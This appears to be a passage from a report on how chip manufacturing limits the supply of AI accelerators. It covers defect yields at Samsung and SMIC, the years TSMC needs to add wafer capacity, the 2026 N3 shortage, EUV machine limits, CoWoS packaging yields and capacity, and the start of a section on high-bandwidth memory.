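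Samsung began making 3-nanometre chips in June 2022, before TSMC, and was the first company to use gate-all-around transistors in production. In 2023 the Korean broker Hi Investment & Securities estimated Samsung's 3-nanometre yield at about 60%, but in 2024 Korean media reported about 20% for the Exynos 2500, a phone processor. Both figures may be fair, because Samsung's first 3-nanometre products were small, simple cryptocurrency-mining chips. Samsung's own product choices are more informative than either figure. Its Galaxy S25 phones, launched in January 2025, used only Qualcomm processors, and the Exynos 2500 did not appear until that summer, in a folding phone. For Samsung's next process generation, New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* relayed a report of yields in the mid-50s per cent but did not specify the chip.

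### SMIC's yields without EUV

The Chinese foundry SMIC, which makes advanced chips for Huawei, cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls. It therefore prints the finest layers of its 7- and 5-nanometre-class processes in repeated passes with older equipment. Each pass adds steps that can introduce defects, and it has to line up precisely with the others. The extra steps also lengthen the cycle time, which slows learning.

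SMIC does not publish yields, and most outside estimates rest on anonymous sources:

- In September 2023, soon after Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, Reuters cited research firms that put the yield of the process below 50%.
- In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips was less than a third of TSMC's.
- In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator and about 50% for the older 910B.
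- In February 2025 the Financial Times put the 910C at close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier.

These numbers are hard to compare without knowing the chip's size. On a die of 6.5 cm², roughly the size of the 910B's, yields of 50%, 40% and 20% imply D0 values of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.25 under the Poisson formula. The first two are close to what TSMC reported for N5 in 2020, and even at 0.25 a phone chip of 1 cm² would yield 78%. The "less than a third" estimate is even more ambiguous. If TSMC's D0 is 0.1, a third of its yield on the large die implies a D0 of about 0.27 at SMIC, but a third of its yield on a phone chip implies about 1.2.

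The 910C's reported yields are also harder to interpret because it combines two dies in one package. If the yields are for finished packages, they include packaging failures, and the yield of each die must be higher. Some Ascend chips also contain dies from TSMC, as the analysis company TechInsights found when it took apart a 910B in 2024. SMIC's accelerator yields were probably between 20% and 50% in 2024 and early 2025, and rising.

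There is less evidence on the newer process. In December 2025 TechInsights found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip used SMIC's 5-nanometre-class technology, and it expected serious yield problems because SMIC was pushing older lithography so far. A working phone chip proves that the process can make a product, but not that SMIC could make a die six times as large at an acceptable cost.

### Phones first, accelerators later

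At TSMC, accelerators have mostly avoided the low yields of early production because phone chips moved to new nodes first. The table compares the first major phone chip on each node with the first large accelerators.

| Node | Phone chip | Accelerator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | Apple A12, September 2018 | Nvidia A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
| N5 | Apple A14, October 2020 | Nvidia H100, October 2022 | 2 years |
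| N3 | Apple A17 Pro, September 2023 | AMD MI350, June 2025 | 21 months |
| N3 | Apple A17 Pro, September 2023 | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | Almost 3 years |

The gap between the first phones and the first data-centre GPUs on a new process is usually about two years, and longer for Nvidia on N3. AMD has sometimes moved faster. It launched a data-centre GPU on N7 in late 2018, within months of the first N7 phones, but the die was only about 3.3 cm².

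Nvidia also tends to use refined versions of a node and to stay on them. The H100 and the later Blackwell generation both use processes in the N5 family, and Blackwell's is a version of N4. Blackwell was still Nvidia's main product in 2025, which TSMC counted as N4's fourth year of volume production.

The order makes sense given the size of the dies. At a D0 of 0.3, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 9% for an H100-sized die and 74% for a 1 cm² phone chip. Phone makers can therefore sell chips from an immature process, and their large orders supply the wafers that engineers learn from.

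Phone makers paid for much, but not all, of this early learning. In 2023 The Information reported that Apple was paying TSMC only for the working chips on its first N3 wafers. If so, TSMC bore much of the cost of the defective chips.

This arrangement is beginning to change. In March 2026, only months after N2 entered volume production, Chiam and colleagues reported that AMD had chosen N2 for the compute dies in its MI400 accelerators. AMD kept the other logic dies in the package on N3, which limits the risk, particularly if the N2 dies are small. AMD's MI300X used compute dies of about 1.2 cm². At a D0 of 0.2, a die that size would yield 79%, compared with 20% for one the size of an H100. AMD can move to a new node early because the dies it exposes to early defects are not much larger than a phone chip.

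Most of the industry has not followed. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all planned to make their main 2026 accelerators on N3, which had been earning revenue since 2023. The simultaneous arrival of so many designs contributed to a shortage of N3 wafers. Phone makers were moving to N2, and their orders will again supply much of the early experience on a new node.

The delay between phone chips and accelerators moving to a new node could shrink further on later nodes. TSMC's A16 process delivers power through the back of the wafer, which adds cost but improves performance, according to AnandTech (2024). Accelerator makers can accept that trade-off more easily than phone makers. TSMC expects to start volume production of the following node, A14, in late 2028. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that A14 was progressing faster than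 N2 had at the same stage, and that both phone and AI customers planned to use it. If accelerators enter production alongside phone chips, their designers will have to use smaller dies, add more spare circuits or accept lower yields at first. AI companies may be willing to pay for those lower yields, but while fabs are full, each failed die would use wafer area that could have supplied a working chip on an older node.

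## Why new wafer capacity takes years

Yield learning gets more chips out of the wafers a fab already produces. Getting more wafers usually means building fabs, which takes so long that TSMC's decisions in 2023 and 2024 largely determined its output in 2026. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest a record $52–56 billion that year. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether this would bring supply and demand closer to balance in 2027, and Wei answered that the money would add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He was counting on it to raise output in 2028 and 2029.

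### From decision to full production

Adding capacity starts with a judgement about demand, because a fab costs billions of dollars whether or not the orders arrive. Wei believes each customer gives him an honest forecast, but he told analysts in July that "all the truth together is not a truth", since every customer expects to win. TSMC therefore questions the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and checks on their data centres to make sure the chips will not sit in storage.

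Builders then put up the fab and its cleanroom, the hall of filtered air where the machines run. TSMC orders these machines, called tools, well in advance, and technicians install them once the cleanroom is ready. Before the ramp can begin, engineers qualify the line by running test wafers until the process and the first products meet their specifications.

| Stage | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
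| Planning capacity with customers | At least 2–3 years ahead | TSMC, January 2026 |
| Building and equipping a fab | 2–3 years | TSMC, January and April 2026 |
| Of which installing and qualifying tools | About 1.5 years or more | TSMC's second Arizona fab |
| Ramp to full volume | 1–2 years | TSMC, April 2026 |
| All of the above for a new process, including its development | 5–7 years | TSMC, July 2026 |

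The figures for building and ramping come from Wei, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He did not say whether the two to three years for building include installing the tools, but they probably do, because TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, expected fabs begun in 2026 to reach volume production in 2028 and 2029. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives a slightly shorter average of 18 to 24 months for construction. On Wei's figures, a new fab for an existing process reaches full output three to five years after work begins.

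Tool shortages can also delay a project. In July, Huang foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans, but by October he called the tool supply tight. Toolmakers also need time to expand their factories. On the July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst mentioned that ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, had just announced extra capacity for 2028.

According to TSMC, building capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more on N2 than on N3, and will cost even more on A14. A forecaster who assumes that wafer output will rise as fast as TSMC's spending will therefore overestimate output.

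### Taiwan and Arizona

TSMC has built faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. It broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018 and began volume production of N5 there in the first half of 2020, less than two and a half years later. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the last quarter of 2024, although it makes N4, a process TSMC already knew well. Two fabs are a small sample, and a company's first fab in a new country is likely to be slow.

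The second Arizona fab better shows how long the later stages take. TSMC had finished the building by January 2026 and planned to move tools in during the year. It expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months after the building was ready. In January, TSMC was still applying for permits to start building a fourth Arizona fab. Tom's Hardware listed that fab as under construction after TSMC's 2026 technology symposium, so the permits did not take long.

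Yield does not explain the difference between Arizona and Taiwan. Wei said in January that defect density in Arizona was almost the same as in Taiwan. But costs are higher in Arizona, and TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years. It also prefers to ramp its newest process in Taiwan, close to the researchers who developed it. Arizona will start making N3 almost five years after Taiwan did.

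In October 2026 TSMC announced another N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn on the earnings call. That is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, less than Wei's two to three years. TSMC may have begun preparing the site before it told investors, so forecasters who measure construction time from the announcement may underestimate it.

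### The N3 shortage of 2026

N3 had been mainly a process for phone and PC chips since it began earning revenue in 2023. Then the main accelerator designers moved to it within about a year of one another. Chiam and colleagues set out the sequence in March 2026:

| Company | Accelerator on N3 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | MI350X, then some of the dies in MI400 | Already on N3 before 2026 |
| Google | TPU v7 | In production during 2025, with a large increase in 2026 |
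| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers in early 2026, high output in the second half |
| Nvidia | Rubin | Ramp during 2026 |

Other chips moved to N3 along with the accelerators. Nvidia makes the Vera processors in its Rubin systems on N3, and the newest network switches and optical links use it too. Nvidia was still early in its move to N3, since SemiAnalysis expected it to ship more of the older Blackwell generation than Rubin in 2026.

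TSMC had not built enough capacity for AI demand. SemiAnalysis dates the start of the AI buildout to late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC reports spending $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three years, which leaves an average of $33 billion a year for 2021 and 2022. Spending then fell to about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, before rising to $40.9 billion in 2025 and a planned $60–64 billion in 2026. Because fabs take two to three years to build, TSMC could have eased the 2026 shortage only by starting more of them in 2023 and 2024.

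TSMC's planning practice made the shortage worse. The company normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a target, then moves its investment to the next process. It had set N3's target when demand came mainly from phones. TSMC did not tell investors until April 2026 that it was departing from this practice and building more N3 fabs.

According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC had run out of cleanroom space, so it could not install more tools even if it had them, and it would be unable to meet demand in full for about two years. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips, including processors and networking, would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

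In the meantime, TSMC has got more out of its existing fabs by converting N5 tools to N3 and moving some process steps to other fabs. SemiAnalysis expected N3 to run at more than 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026. These measures seem to have helped. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 28% in the last quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while the company's total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up a steady share of total revenue, N3 revenue grew by about 60% in those three quarters, before any of the new N3 fabs had opened. Higher prices account for some of that growth, so the number of wafers must have grown less.

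### Taking wafers from phones

The other quick source of N3 wafers is somebody else's order. SemiAnalysis saw phones as the likeliest donor, because rising memory prices were making them more expensive and weakening sales. It estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated what accelerator makers could do with some of them:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
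|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | About 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000. At that rate, the 1.5 million additional TPUs from the larger transfer would equal almost two quarters of output.

The estimate may even be cautious, since it implies only between six and seven Rubin GPUs per wafer. A Rubin GPU has two large compute dies, and a wafer holds 72 dies the size of an H100's, so even a 50% yield would give about 18 GPUs. SemiAnalysis may have allowed for the N3 wafers that the rest of a Rubin system needs, or for poor early yields. The extra accelerators would also need memory and packaging, as SemiAnalysis pointed out.

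There is little sign so far that phone makers have given up much capacity. Wei said in April that the market for cheaper phones had softened, but that high-end phones, which use the most advanced chips, were doing better. He also denied favouring some customers over others. TSMC's phone revenue fell from about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Phones' share of total revenue fell more sharply, from 32% to 21%, mainly because revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion. These totals cover every process, so the shift within N3 could be larger as phone makers move to N2.

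Shifting wafers from other products to AI chips can also raise AI output, but only for a while. TSMC expects its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to have grown elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, or about 80% a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Its combined N3 and N5 capacity is growing by only 25% a year. Accelerator shipments could grow faster than capacity because they took a rising share of the wafers. On SemiAnalysis's figures, raising AI's share of N3 output from 60% to 86% gives it about 43% more wafers without any new capacity, but raising it from 86% to 100% would add just 16%. After 2027, growth in AI wafers will depend mostly on new fabs, so a forecast that extends the 2022–2026 trend will be too high unless those fabs open fast enough.

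### What TSMC is building

TSMC built or converted about nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four before. In October it had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. It plans 13 for advanced processes and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere.

The first new N3 fab, in Tainan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona in the third quarter, a second in Tainan in early 2028, and one in Japan later that year. The Japanese date is the least certain. TSMC originally planned that fab for older processes, and Tom's Hardware described its construction as stalled, although TSMC said in October that the project was going smoothly.

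TSMC is ramping N2 at several fab phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung at once, and it expects first-year capacity to be 45% higher than N3's was. Tom's Hardware used press reports about N3 to estimate that this means around 90,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026. TSMC plans to expand the combined capacity of N2 and its successor A16 by 70% a year through 2028, which would bring it to about 260,000 wafer starts a month by the end of that year. Wei said in October that annual capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027. Fabs that opened partway through 2026 will count for a whole year in 2027, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean faster construction.

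AI companies will not get all of these wafers, because phone makers are also moving to N2. Forecasters also should not count every announcement. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but Wei gave no schedule and said the pace would depend on the market.

Buyers can switch to other manufacturers, but not quickly. DigiTimes reported in July that the shortage was pushing orders towards other manufacturers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). Samsung has won orders for some of Tesla's AI chips. But Wei said that a designer needs two to three years to make full use of a new process, and another one to two years to ramp up production. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but chip designs are specific to a manufacturer's process, so switching requires a new design.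 TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC runs the plant.

The shortage had not eased by late 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that N3 and N2 were both still short and that Nvidia and Apple had most of the supply, with Amazon's chip unit gaining some N3. In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Analysts expect it to spend more in 2027, about $75 billion on average in a Bloomberg survey, but by Wei's estimate most of the resulting wafers would arrive in 2029 or later. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. In January he had hoped that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029, but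 by October he could not tell whether it was narrowing or widening.

### EUV machines as the next limit

Once TSMC has enough cleanrooms, it will need machines to fill them. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines may be the hardest to get. ASML is the only company that makes them, and it sold fewer than 50 in each of 2024 and 2025.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe, assumes that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031, building on an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. If those machines made only AI chips, they could in theory supply 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 to 2031, measured by the electrical power the computers draw. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026.

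Suppose that 300 machines were in use at the start of 2026 and that the number rises steadily to 700 over six years. The average of 500 machines gives 3,000 machine-years of work, or roughly three and a half to four machine-years for each of the 780 to 870 gigawatts. At that rate, 700 machines could supply 180 to 200 gigawatts in 2031 alone. ASML would have to deliver about 67 machines a year to reach 700, so the estimate already assumes that the company expands.

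Other chips need EUV too, including phone processors and memory. If AI got half of the capacity, the total would fall to between 390 and 430 gigawatts, not far above the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031. The one-half share is an assumption, and experience with N3 suggests that AI buyers could get a larger share by outbidding others.

The limit is flexible in other ways too. A process with fewer EUV layers, such as N3E, lets the same machines handle more wafers. Newer accelerators also do more work per watt, so a ceiling in gigawatts leaves room for growth in H100-equivalents. But Zheng reported that TSMC does not plan to use High-NA EUV, ASML's next generation of machines, until 2030. Until then TSMC depends on the current type, and ASML's extra capacity to build them arrives only in 2028. If installing and qualifying the additional machines takes as long as it has in Arizona,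 they will add few accelerators before 2030.

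## Advanced packaging as a limit on accelerator output

TSMC's CoWoS lines, which join compute dies to their memory, are separate from its fabs, so packaging can run short while the fabs have spare capacity, as happened in 2023. Packaging also has its own yield, and in 2024 low packaging yield delayed Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the Hopper generation (H100 and H200).

### How CoWoS works

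Accelerators need CoWoS mainly because of their memory. Each HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over a connection 1,024 bits wide, 16 times the width of ordinary DDR5 memory. A circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, as Patel, Xie and Wong explained in *AI Capacity Constraints* (2023), written for SemiAnalysis. The original form of CoWoS provides it in four main steps:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of silicon interposers, which contain fine wiring and vertical connections but no transistors.
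2. Machines place tested compute dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and bond them to it through tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" part of the name.
3. The line seals the parts in resin and grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections. The silicon left is only about 0.1 mm thick.
4. Machines cut the wafer into separate assemblies and mount each one on a package substrate, which has coarser wiring.

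An H100 has seven pieces on its interposer: the GPU die, five HBM stacks, and a blank piece of silicon that fills the place of a sixth stack and supports the package.

This original form, CoWoS-S, uses a single slab of silicon as its interposer. The slab is much larger than the 858 mm² that lithography equipment can print in one exposure, known as the reticle limit. TSMC therefore stitches several exposures together, and it reached about 3.5 reticles with AMD's MI300. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) called that the practical limit in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, because thin silicon is brittle and harder to handle as it gets larger.

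CoWoS-L replaces most of CoWoS-S's silicon slab with an organic layer containing copper wiring. Small silicon bridges inside that layer provide dense connections only where neighbouring dies need them. The organic layer is less brittle, so packages can be larger, but manufacturers have to position the bridges very accurately. Silicon and organic material also expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at about $17,000, compared with $12,000 for CoWoS-S.

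### Why a failed package is expensive

When a package fails, the good dies and memory lost with it are worth far more than the packaging itself. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US accelerator designers spent about $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging, $7.0 billion on compute dies and $31.5 billion on HBM. On average, a failed unit therefore wastes about $4.60 of dies and memory for every dollar of packaging.

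Small losses also multiply, because one bad attachment can ruin the whole package. Nvidia's B200 has two GPU dies and eight HBM stacks, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). If each of the ten attachments succeeds 99% of the time, the package yield is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The table repeats the calculation for an H100 and for a package with 30 parts, about the number TSMC plans for 2028.

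| Success rate per attachment | H100, 7 parts | B200, 10 parts | 2028 package, 30 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.5% | 97% | 95% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

To ship a million B200s at 90% yield, Nvidia would have to start about 1.1 million packages. The failures would destroy more than 200,000 GPU dies and 800,000 HBM stacks. At 98%, they would destroy about 40,000 dies and 160,000 stacks. The example assumes that attachments fail independently, so it leaves out faults such as warping that affect a whole package at once.

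Actual yields are near the top of this range. Epoch AI uses yields of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S. It models CoWoS-L yields as starting lower and improving through 2025, but remaining slightly below those of CoWoS-S.

### How fast capacity has grown

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the monthly figures come from analysts and from equipment suppliers' comments to the press. Epoch AI compiled ranges for the end of each year from 2023 to 2026, but more recent reports give higher figures for 2026. In July 2026 TechNews, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that Mizuho Securities had raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 wafers a month to 140,000. The same month, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relayed market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese version of Chen's report,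 added that equipment makers expected more than 130,000 a month by the end of 2026, up from an original plan of 110,000.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI, from analysts |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI, from analysts |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI, from analysts |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI, from analysts |
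| End of 2026 | Over 130,000 | Equipment makers, in Eastmoney |
| 2026 | 140,000 | Mizuho, in TechNews |
| 2027 | About 200,000 as a minimum | Equipment makers, in Eastmoney |
| End of 2027 | 240,000–260,000 | Market hopes, in Eastmoney |

TSMC does give growth rates, which offer a rough check. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports TSMC's statement at its May 2026 symposium that its capacity for CoWoS and SoIC, a method of stacking dies, would grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. If CoWoS alone grew at 80% from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, it would reach 126,000 a year later and 227,000 at the end of 2027. These figures are closer to the reports from July than to the older range of 90,000 to 110,000. However, CoWoS and SoIC may be growing at different rates.

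Packaging capacity is growing much faster than TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity, which is increasing by 25% a year. This is partly because packaging lines don't need EUV machines. Chen put the lead time for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, whereas a new fab takes two to three years to build and equip. A packaging shortage should therefore be shorter than a wafer shortage if TSMC has a building ready for the tools.

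### The shortage of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and orders for Nvidia's H100 soon exceeded what the supply chain could deliver. Patel and colleagues reported that by July 2023 the H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024. New customers therefore had to wait at least six months, even though Nvidia was increasing production towards more than 400,000 H100s a quarter.

TSMC had plenty of wafer capacity because demand for PCs and phones was weak, and its N5 process was running at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered more H100 wafers than TSMC could package and left them, almost finished, in TSMC's die bank until CoWoS packaging lines were free. TSMC could not relieve the packaging shortage by taking capacity from phones or PCs, because AI chips already accounted for most CoWoS demand. AI orders had used up the remaining spare CoWoS capacity in the first quarter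 of 2023. HBM was also scarce, but Patel and colleagues called CoWoS "the real bottleneck".

Yield explains very little of this shortage. A higher yield of H100 dies would only have put more dies into storage. CoWoS-S was fairly mature, and raising its yield from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's 95–99% range would have increased output by about 4%. TSMC's CoWoS capacity, by contrast, rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later.

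TSMC could expand that fast partly because it already had space for more tools. The packaging plant it opened in Zhunan, Taiwan, in June 2023 had room for perhaps a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, across several kinds of packaging, but most of it lacked tools. TSMC could also reuse some machines from an older packaging method for phone chips, because both methods include steps such as plating, grinding and moulding. Demand still kept pace with the new capacity, and AI chip designers were using nearly all of it in early 2025.

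### The Blackwell problem of 2024

Yield problems delayed Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in 2024. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, and its two large GPU dies exchange 10 terabytes a second through bridges in the package. Nvidia and TSMC aimed to reach more than a million chips a quarter very quickly. That August, CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* relayed reports that Blackwell would be at least three months late.

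Nvidia confirmed the yield problem later that month in its *Form 8-K* (2024), which said it had changed the GPU's mask, the pattern used to print the die, "to improve production yield". Its gross margin had fallen from 78.4% to 75.1% in a quarter, partly because it had written down "low-yielding Blackwell material". The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* put the quarter's write-down at $908 million, mainly for failed Blackwell parts. According to TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that a design flaw had caused the low yield and that Nvidia was entirely to blame.

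Nvidia did not explain the flaw in detail. Patel and colleagues pointed to warping caused by uneven expansion, and reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges as well as the GPU's top wiring layers and solder bumps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* noted that nobody had officially confirmed the warping. Huang told analysts that the fix needed no functional changes, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). A redesign of the GPU's top layers would fit Nvidia's account, since it would require new masks without changing what the chip does.

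Nvidia would have been short of Blackwells even if yields had been good. TSMC had spent two years building CoWoS-S lines, but Nvidia was now moving its orders to CoWoS-L. TSMC had to equip a new plant for CoWoS-L and convert lines at an older one, which made output uneven during the transition. In August, with the mask change complete, Nvidia said that demand was well above supply and would remain so into 2025. Epoch AI dates the recovery of yields to late 2024, so the continuing shortage in 2025 was mostly due to limited capacity.

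The length of the delay depends on the milestone:

| Milestone | Earlier plan | Later plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia starts shipping Blackwell | May–July 2024 | Samples shipped on time, production shipments from November 2024–January 2025 |
| First GB200 server racks | Late October to early November 2024 | January 2025, then early December 2024 |

Production slipped by about one or two quarters, but the first racks were only about a month late. Patel and colleagues had expected the problem to reduce early volumes more than it delayed the first shipments. Quartz reported that Huang had given the original shipping date on Nvidia's previous earnings call. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* is the source for the server dates.

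Nvidia made more Hoppers in the meantime, which made up for part of the computing power the world lost to the missing Blackwells. Nvidia also planned a smaller Blackwell, the B200A, with one GPU die and four HBM stacks, which CoWoS-S lines or other packaging companies could have handled. A forecaster who models only the newest chip would miss this kind of substitution.

As with TSMC's change from N3B to N3E, a smooth learning curve would have missed both the fault and its sudden repair through a design change. A forecast can better represent such events by including a chance, each time packaging technology changes, that the new product will be a few months late.

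### High yield and tight supply in 2026

By 2026 TSMC had largely solved the yield problem, even for packages well beyond the old 3.5-reticle limit. At the May symposium it reported yields above 98% for CoWoS at 5.5 reticles. In August Jun He, its vice president for advanced packaging, said that yields were consistently above 98% for several customers' products and had reached 99% for some, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). These are TSMC's own figures, given while Intel was competing for its packaging customers, but they are close to what Epoch AI assumes for mature CoWoS-S.

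At a yield of 98%, eliminating every remaining failure would raise output by only 2%, about as much as TSMC gains in two weeks if it expands capacity by 80% a year.

Supply nevertheless stayed short. On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Jun He said in August that TSMC had nearly doubled capacity each year for three years and was "getting very close" to meeting demand, but Chen still found CoWoS in short supply in September. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, which TSMC had not confirmed, that the company might raise prices by up to a fifth. TSMC would be less likely to consider such an increase if it expected to have spare capacity soon.

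Jun He also named memory and package substrates as bottlenecks. The substrates contain ABF, an insulating film that separates their wiring layers. He expected their supply to be tight for several years. More CoWoS lines would not help if there were too few substrates to mount the finished assemblies on.

### Larger packages use up the new capacity

Counting wafers overstates how many more accelerators TSMC can package, because each package is getting larger. TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle package with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks for 2028, and a larger one with 24 stacks for 2029. Its earlier roadmap stopped at 9.5 reticles (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*).

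The table gives a rough geometric estimate of the effect for square interposers on a 300 mm wafer with an unusable 3 mm edge. Real interposers have other shapes, so actual numbers will differ somewhat.

| Interposer size | Area | Packages per wafer | Share of wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | 3,003 mm² | About 15 | 64% |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 mm² | About 10 | 67% |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 3 | 51% |

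If TSMC increased capacity from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month while every customer moved from 3.5-reticle to 5.5-reticle packages, wafer output would rise by 86%, but package output would rise by only 24%, from about 1.05 million to 1.3 million a month. In practice, customers will move at different times, so larger packages will offset less of the increase in wafer capacity.

Each larger package holds more silicon and memory, so computing power grows faster than the number of packages. At 14 reticles, however, square packages waste so much of the round wafer that even the total area of packaged silicon per wafer is about a quarter lower than at 5.5 reticles. Larger packages are also harder to make. To keep a 98% yield, the failure rate per attachment can be about 0.2% for a package with ten parts but only 0.07% for one with 30. TSMC may therefore have to repeat some of its yield learning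 with every increase in size.

### Intel and the outside packaging companies

For customers who cannot get enough CoWoS, SemiAnalysis considers Intel's EMIB-T the most credible alternative for large accelerators and expects Google to use it in its ninth-generation TPU. EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges, as CoWoS-L does, but places the bridges in the package substrate and needs no large interposer. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that, according to Intel, package size was more than six reticles and would exceed eight by the end of the year and twelve by 2028.

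Companies that specialise in assembly and testing are also expanding. In 2024, Patel and colleagues listed Amkor, ASE's subsidiary SPIL and Samsung as other suppliers that could package the simpler B200A for Nvidia. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026), a digest of a Taiwanese press report, described Nvidia and the large cloud companies as turning to Amkor and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. These companies can take over simpler products or parts of the process sooner than they can copy the largest CoWoS-L packages, because each new supplier has to prove that it can make a given design reliably.

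Whether EMIB-T increases the supply of accelerators depends partly on its yield, which Chang and Chao reported as about 90%. If packaging is the scarcest input, every working EMIB-T package adds to supply, and a buyer may accept the extra waste of dies and memory. If memory is scarcer, that waste matters more. A million sets of dies and HBM would produce about 980,000 accelerators at TSMC's yield and 900,000 at Intel's, so moving them to Intel would reduce output by about 80,000 until Intel's yield improved.

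## High-bandwidth memory as a limit on accelerator output

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM in AI accelerators. Accelerators need a lot of it because large models have too many parameters to fit on the processor die, and the processor sits idle whenever data arrives too slowly. HBM was already scarce in 2023, though CoWoS packaging was scarcer. By October 2026, customers were asking SK hynix for more than twice as much as it could supply, according to a Chinese report on the company's earnings call (Dong, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

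### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is made from DRAM, the type of memory used in ordinary computers. The maker etches narrow holes into each memory wafer and fills them with metal, forming through-silicon vias (TSVs) that carry signals vertically from one die to the next. The maker then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. After testing the wafer and cutting it into dies, the maker stacks the dies on a base die, which controls the stack and connects it to the accelerator.

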